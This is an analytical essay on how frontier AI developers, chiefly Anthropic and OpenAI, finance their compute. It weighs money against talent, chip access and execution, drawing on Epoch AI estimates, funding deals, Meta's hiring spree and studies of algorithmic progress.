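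The demand is still real. Anthropic's customers pay it money, and the possible $77 billion from these three suppliers is less than a tenth of its commitments. The main weakness is that the suppliers' money may not be available when Anthropic needs it. Google's funding depends on Anthropic reaching revenue targets, and Google can postpone payments tied to them. Amazon provides its funding in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A year of poor sales could reduce Anthropic's income and its access to supplier financing at the same time.

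Large technology companies used to pay for nearly all of their data centers with cash from their businesses, but that is changing. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned up to $520 billion of capital spending in 2026, while their operations brought in about $420 billion of cash in 2025. Even if that cash grew by a fifth, it would fall just short of $520 billion and leave nothing for dividends or share buybacks. In October 2026 Meta sought to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares to finance AI, according to Radar Digital. Bondholders and shareholders may therefore still end up funding a commitment that moves from an AI developer to a cloud company.

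### Whether financing limits the growth of compute

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. It cited nearly $50 billion of debt for a program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's run-rate revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI took this as evidence that lenders would finance future growth, and thought other developers could use the same method.

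The timing makes this a weaker test than it appears. 董 reports that the chip deal, which makes up more than two thirds of the debt, closed in early June 2026. By then Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion and it had just raised $65 billion from investors. The lenders could see customers paying for Claude, so much of the money backed a company that had already grown fivefold.

The method may also be hard to repeat at a much larger scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first in a program to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost roughly $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, its guarantees would reach $600 billion. Few lenders would believe that any supplier could honor guarantees that large if several AI developers failed in the same year. Later deals would need more guarantors,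 or lenders willing to lend without a guarantee at a higher interest rate.

Epoch AI argues that a record of payments will reassure lenders and make later deals cheaper. Other kinds of lending, including aircraft leasing, grew this way. But building that record takes time, and the first racks were only starting to arrive in the summer of 2026.

Financing became harder to get in the autumn. On October 25 Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, and predicted that many small cloud companies would fail. Musk has an interest in the matter, because SpaceX competes with those companies for customers. But Anthropic also warned, more mildly, in its amended filing that some suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late, raise prices or not deliver at all.

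The Nasdaq Composite then dropped 5.5% on November 5, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares, and they can make lenders more cautious.

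Anthropic had little trouble raising money even then. On November 18 it priced 956 million new shares above the range it had proposed earlier that month (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI was meanwhile struggling to fill a much smaller round. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore held for Anthropic through the worst of the sell-off, but there was much less support that autumn for applying it to every developer. It is weakest for suppliers like Lambda and Nscale, which have to raise money in the same market before they can deliver what Anthropic has ordered.

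## How to weigh money against talent, access to chips and execution

In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." According to Kim, OpenAI wrote that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, compared with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, and that its lead was widening. By the end of July, Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion.

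Some people think the size of funding commitments is a poor guide to which company will lead, for different reasons. Dario Amodei stresses execution. He said in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending "somewhat less than some of the other players" and that some of them didn't understand the risks they were taking. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, stresses talent. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, with more companies than ideas. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, stresses access to chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us." He blamed export bans on advanced chips instead.

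The claims about talent, access to chips and execution need separate tests, because one could be right and the others wrong. The test for execution is to compare what developers achieve with similar amounts of compute. The test for talent is to look at what happened when companies paid enormous sums for it. Access matters separately from money only if buyers who had the money still couldn't get chips or power.

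### Anthropic and OpenAI

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measured this compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
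| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Anthropic's middle estimate is about two thirds of OpenAI's. The intervals overlap, but other evidence also puts Anthropic well behind. Its cloud bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

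At the end of 2025, Anthropic had two thirds of OpenAI's compute. Its run-rate revenue was $9 billion, while OpenAI's was about $20 billion. OpenAI was therefore earning about $11,500 a year per H100-equivalent, compared with $7,600 for Anthropic. Anthropic pulled ahead only later, so these figures don't show that it did so with two thirds of the compute.

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning more, but it had also bought much more compute, spending $9.9 billion that quarter. If OpenAI spread its $50 billion of compute spending evenly over the year, it spent $12.5 billion that quarter, so Anthropic's bill had risen to about 80% of OpenAI's. Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar it spent on compute, compared with about 80 cents for OpenAI.

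That twofold difference is the best evidence in this comparison that execution matters. Some of the difference comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of product. OpenAI serves around a billion people, most of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough to increase demand sharply around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Building the right product at the right moment is a form of execution, but it doesn't show that Anthropic gets better models from the same chips.

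Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, but acknowledged that the company can't see their training data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Anthropic has acted as if compute matters. In December 2025 it told investors that it would spend $180 billion on rented servers through 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth up to $517 billion over about ten years, for at least 14.8 gigawatts, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, 龙's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. OpenAI was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030 and had raised its forecast of compute spending by then from $665 billion to about $750 billion.

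OpenAI's memo was therefore a poor forecast of revenue in 2026, but OpenAI was right to warn that a shortage of compute would limit what Anthropic could offer. Kim found Claude often unusable that spring because of heavy demand. Anthropic solved the problem by paying high prices for compute at short notice, which it could afford because customers and investors had given it so much money.

### Large clusters without a lead

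xAI is a common example of a company with enormous data centers and no lead. It opened Colossus 1, then the largest AI data center, in August 2024, and its Grok 4 set a record for the cost of a training run in July 2025. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, along with part of its successor, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025.

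xAI rented half of its compute to Anthropic, a competitor, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had been short of compute for its own products. It had chips but too few customers, so the chips were worth more to Anthropic. This supports the view that compute alone doesn't produce a leading business.

xAI had the least compute of the five developers, about half as much as Anthropic. Its data centers were famous because they were large single sites that it built very quickly, while its rivals spread their chips over many places. xAI trailed the others, as it would have if compute decided everything.

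SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is also continuing with training. It plans to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what xAI used in 2025. The chips have also been a good investment. In October 2026 SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh attributes to its AI business.

Google is a better example of a rich company whose resources did not give it a clear lead. At the end of 2025 it owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly five million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind probably used more compute than Anthropic, but in May 2026 Epoch AI thought DeepMind was behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding agents.

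A parent company's spending is also a poor measure of its AI lab's resources. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs services such as video recommendations. Epoch AI's middle estimate of DeepMind's compute is less than a third of what Google owns. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show.

### Chinese developers

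The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, although their developers spend far less. Z.ai spent about $216 million on R&D compute in a year and MiniMax about $141 million, while OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, 23 to 35 times as much.

OpenAI's final training runs cost 15 to 18 times as much as those of MiniMax and Z.ai. Arriving later makes a model cheaper to train, but a lag of a few months explains only a small part of this gap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer six months behind needs about 2.4 times less compute, and one a year behind needs six times less.

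Something else must explain the rest. The companies may have been further behind, aimed for smaller models or had better methods. They also learned from the leaders' published work and products. Better methods could let a small company take the lead, but copying works only while somebody else pays to find out what works.

DeepSeek is the company people most often cite for building strong models with limited resources. Its V3 model, whose final training run cost $5.6 million, is good evidence that a skilled team can stay close to the frontier cheaply. But V3 was not the best model when it came out, and no Chinese developer has yet shown that a skilled team can stay ahead of rivals that have many times its compute.

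### What Meta got for its pay offers

Meta spent heavily on talent after its Llama 4 models were poorly received in April 2025. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new lab called Meta Superintelligence Labs. That June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years.

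Offers like this seem less strange when compared with the cost of compute. Deitke's package comes to $62.5 million a year, which would rent about 3,600 H100s at $2 an hour. By the end of 2025, Meta's lab was using the equivalent of about a million H100s, which would cost about $17 billion a year to rent at that price. If one researcher helps the lab use its chips 0.4% more effectively, the gain covers the cost of the package.

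High pay for researchers is evidence of large compute budgets as well as scarce talent. A researcher who improves training by 1% saves $1 million for a company that spends $100 million on compute, and $170 million for one that spends $17 billion. Compute also helps attract researchers, who want to test their ideas. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised Meta's new lab "industry-leading levels of compute" as well as money.

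The hiring had not put Meta in the lead by December 2026, when the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Nearly a year after the hiring began, Epoch AI still described the company as "spending big to try to catch up".

This is weak evidence that money can't buy talent. Meta started well behind, and its rivals kept improving while its new team built the tools and data it needed to train a large model. We also don't know how Meta would have done without the new staff, which we would need to know to judge whether they were worth the money. Still, Meta had money, chips and famous researchers at the same time, and it didn't catch up within about a year and a half.

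### Start-ups funded on their founders' names

Investors have also put billions of dollars into new companies mainly because of who founded them.

| Start-up | Best-known founder | Early funding | Early record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | Dario Amodei, from OpenAI | about $700 million by 2022 | released Claude in 2023; reached $1 billion of run-rate revenue around the end of 2024 |
| Inflection AI (2022) | Mustafa Suleyman, from DeepMind | $1.3 billion in 2023 | released a chatbot, Pi; Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff in 2024 |
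| xAI (2023) | Elon Musk | $12 billion in 2024 | released Grok 4, a frontier model, in 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever, from OpenAI | $3 billion by April 2025 | no product by the end of 2025; a co-founder left for Meta |
| Thinking Machines Lab (2025) | Mira Murati, from OpenAI | $2 billion in 2025 | released a tool for customizing other companies' open-weight models; three co-founders left within a year |

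A well-known founder can raise money without a product. The record of turning that money into a frontier model is mixed. Anthropic and xAI both built one, but they went on to raise many billions more for compute. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines had released a frontier model of its own by the end of 2025.

The departures are a problem for investors who pay for talent, because a company can own its chips but not its researchers, who can leave before it has spent the investors' money. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, reportedly turned down an offer from Meta worth as much as $1.5 billion, a figure Meta disputed, and then joined Meta a few months later.

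These start-ups also have too little money to test whether talent can replace compute at the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, $2 billion rents about 114,000 H100s for a year, with nothing left for salaries. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. Sutskever has argued that the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks, because rivals use much of their compute to serve customers. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, so its R&D compute alone was roughly seven or eight times what $2 billion would rent.

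### When money couldn't buy chips, memory or power

Chips have been scarce for most of the time since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Elon Musk said in 2023 that GPUs were harder to get than drugs. In February 2025, Altman said OpenAI had to release GPT-4.5 in stages because it had run out of GPUs, even though the company had raised $6.6 billion a few months earlier.

US export rules limited Chinese developers' access to chips, separately from how much money they had. In 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and a year later it also banned sales there of the H800, the weaker version that DeepSeek used for V3. Companies with more money could buy smuggled chips or computing time abroad, but they couldn't order the banned chips directly from Nvidia.

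Power and memory ran short next. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in storage because it lacked buildings with enough power to run them. SK Hynix, the leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, said around the same time that it had already sold all its output for 2026.

Demand then grew even faster. A May 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page found that demand for tokens was rising much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. The price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. That month, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for the use of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. For Colossus 1 alone, that would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, more than twice the price of a one-year H100 contract in March. Including the part of Colossus 2 lowers the figure,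 but Epoch AI still thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

This deal can support either side. Anthropic couldn't get enough chips from its usual suppliers, so access was a real limit. But it got them from a direct competitor by paying a high price. In most shortages, the richest buyers pay more or wait longer, while somebody else goes without.

Delays are harder to solve with money. Epoch AI points out that an undeveloped site can't replace one that already has permits and a large power connection. Anthropic got around this by using five sites that several developers already controlled, so that construction could go ahead in parallel. 龙 says grid connections, government approvals, local opposition and parts shortages could still delay its plans. A company that arranged its power two years ago has an advantage over one that has just raised twice as much money.

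Chip scarcity could become a harder limit in a few years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster each year than the world total, they would use about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Until then they can outbid other users, but after that their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs chips, however much money they raise.

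Chip shortages also end, so access to chips gives a company a lasting advantage only if it keeps getting them before others do. The Information's report of unsold servers and falling rents in late 2026 suggests that this shortage may have been easing.

### How much compute new ideas need

If good ideas need little compute, a talented team could compete without much money. To test whether they do, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations the original experiments used and how powerful the hardware was.

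Many of the experiments were tiny. The paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a machine with eight GPUs. That much compute would cost about $56 on modern H100s, assuming 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they were ways of doing the same arithmetic faster. Testing some of those took a lot of hardware, but only briefly.

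Barnett then found that researchers could still have made about half of the innovations without using more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half would also have been possible with hardware no more powerful than eight H100s, which cost about $140,000 a year to rent.

This seems to be good news for small teams, but the method leaves out most of the compute that research uses. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so the count omits failed ideas, early exploration and the larger tests that developers run before using an idea in an expensive model. The list also excludes whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully, so the limits might have blocked fewer ideas than the count suggests.

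The compute required is also rising. It grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9- to 3.4-fold) among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of training. If this continued, a typical innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would cost about $1.4 million at the prices above. A small company could afford a few experiments at that price, but couldn't afford to have hundreds of them fail.

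Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses research suggesting that most of the gains came from a few ideas that work much better in large runs. These include the transformer and better rules for balancing a model's size against its training data. The new rules made almost no difference at 10^20 FLOP but reduced the compute needed for frontier runs by a factor of ten or more.

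The research estimates that algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, or 3.5 times a year, measured on the growing training runs of those years. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155 times, or 1.9 times a year.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* found a similar pattern in experiments with small language models. Methods that should work at any size gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, while those that depend on scale made the smallest models worse and only caught up with the standard approach as the models grew. A team that could afford only the smallest tests might have rejected some of the most valuable ideas.

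The comparison with 10^18 FLOP is extreme, though, because a run of that size costs about $1.40 today and even a poor start-up can afford far more. Davidson (2026) also points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect is small over short periods. In an example with invented numbers, a company triples its training compute in a year and measures an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. With compute held at the earlier level, the gain is still 2.5-fold. A company that can't expand its compute for a year therefore loses little of the benefit of new ideas, while one that stays tiny for eight years loses most of it.

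### How much of a model's performance comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate money from skill statistically. They collected the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test with difficult questions in many subjects. They estimated how much of each score came from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the company that made the model, and the model itself.

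Compute accounts for 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models. Across all 809 models studied, the company that built a model accounts for 14 to 18% of the differences in scores. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company is unlikely to stay ahead without superior access to compute, and that proprietary methods matter more for making small models cheap.

The 80 to 90% figure comes from comparing frontier models with much smaller ones, not with each other. In the study, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Even if all of that extra compute had gone into training a single model, it would have raised a 50% score to about 53%.

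Differences in skill can easily outweigh a gap that small. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, models in the top tenth for efficiency got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as those in the bottom tenth. Some of that spread comes from models built for special purposes, so it overstates the differences between flagships. But the finding fits OpenAI's experience. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3, an early reasoning model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index to o3's 149, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

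The results for individual companies need careful interpretation. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. But the compute totals leave out the stronger models that wrote much of the training text for Microsoft's small phi models, so its higher figure doesn't show that it had the best researchers.

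The estimate of compute growth may also be too high. Mertens and colleagues say the top models' compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, and they compare Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI's middle cost estimate for GPT-4.5 implies about 3 × 10^26, so the increase between those two was probably closer to 300-fold. Even with that smaller increase, compute would explain nearly three times as much of the improvement as shared progress in algorithms.

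The data end in March 2025, before coding agents became a large business and before Anthropic overtook OpenAI. They support the idea that a developer needs a lot of compute to compete at all, but they are also consistent with better execution making a large difference among the few developers that have it.

### Whether AI researchers make people or chips scarcer

AI agents now do part of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI can supply research labor, human talent may become less scarce, and chips could become more or less important.

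How much weight to give talent relative to chips depends on whether labor can replace compute in research. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas a month and enough chips to test 100. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the lab gains nothing unless it can buy more chips or get better at choosing which ideas to test. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other.

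*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily compute can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, so the paper looks at how far the companies shifted from researchers toward compute. It measures this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of compute to researchers when their relative price changes by 1%. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

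The first model estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which would make them good substitutes. The second model assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest frontier model, which get more expensive as models grow. Its estimate was about −0.1, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

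The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which in effect fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments each company could run. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second result badly wrong. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute, which suggests that a third is far too low.

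*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise calls the evidence mixed and says the answer depends on whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. Barnett's figures suggest they may not, since the compute behind published innovations grew 2.5-fold a year while frontier training compute grew about fivefold. But Barnett left out large-scale validation, the kind of experiment most likely to need more compute as frontier training runs grow.

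If compute is the limit, slower spending could delay AI progress by years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments. They measure AI's ability by how long a software task it can complete half of the time, where length is the time the task takes people. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of this measure. Using OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028, they find that AI would first complete month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. This delay follows directly from their assumption, so it is an estimate of the effect of slower spending if compute is the limit, not evidence that compute is the limit.

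Kaplan said in December 2026 that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Tadepalli argues that AI agents give a company reason to buy more chips. Both points suggest that compute is the limit. Kaplan also credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, but researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute.

AI agents that do research also need chips. When an agent takes over a person's work, the company pays for inference instead of a salary, so money buys research more directly. Skilled people would still matter for choosing problems and judging results, but a company with more compute and a better unreleased model could also have more research labor. That would make Sutskever's bet on a small team less likely to succeed.

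### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of execution would compare developers that used the same amount of compute over the same period. It would count chips in use, not chips that a parent company owns or has ordered for 2029. The compute total would also include the experiments behind a model and any larger model that generated its training data.

The companies compared would need similar starting points, because a follower can learn from the leader. The result they are compared on should also fit the question. Revenue depends on products, prices and how many people use the service for free, while a benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone wants to buy the model.

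No real comparison meets all of these conditions, though Grok 4 and GPT-5 come close in some ways. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with around a fifth of the training compute, but OpenAI also had far more compute for experiments before the final run.

To measure the effect of talent, we would compare two similar labs after only one hired a famous team. For access to chips, we would compare companies with equal funds, only some of which could get chips. Export controls come closest to providing the second comparison, but Chinese developers also differ from American ones in pay, customers and how much they can learn from the leaders.

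Even a perfect comparison of today's leaders would include only five companies. If their results were pure chance, the one with the most compute would come first only one time in five, so Anthropic's success in 2026 is not much evidence that compute doesn't matter. Epoch AI also chose these five because they probably had the most compute, and comparing only such companies can understate how much it matters. Height is similarly a poor guide to who scores most in professional basketball because nearly all the players are tall.

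These arguments mostly leave out the companies that failed. Inflection had a famous founder, experienced researchers, $1.3 billion and plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s, but it stopped competing at the frontier within a year of raising the money. If Inflection had won and Anthropic had sold itself to Amazon in 2024, people would now say that Inflection's talent and execution had made its success inevitable.
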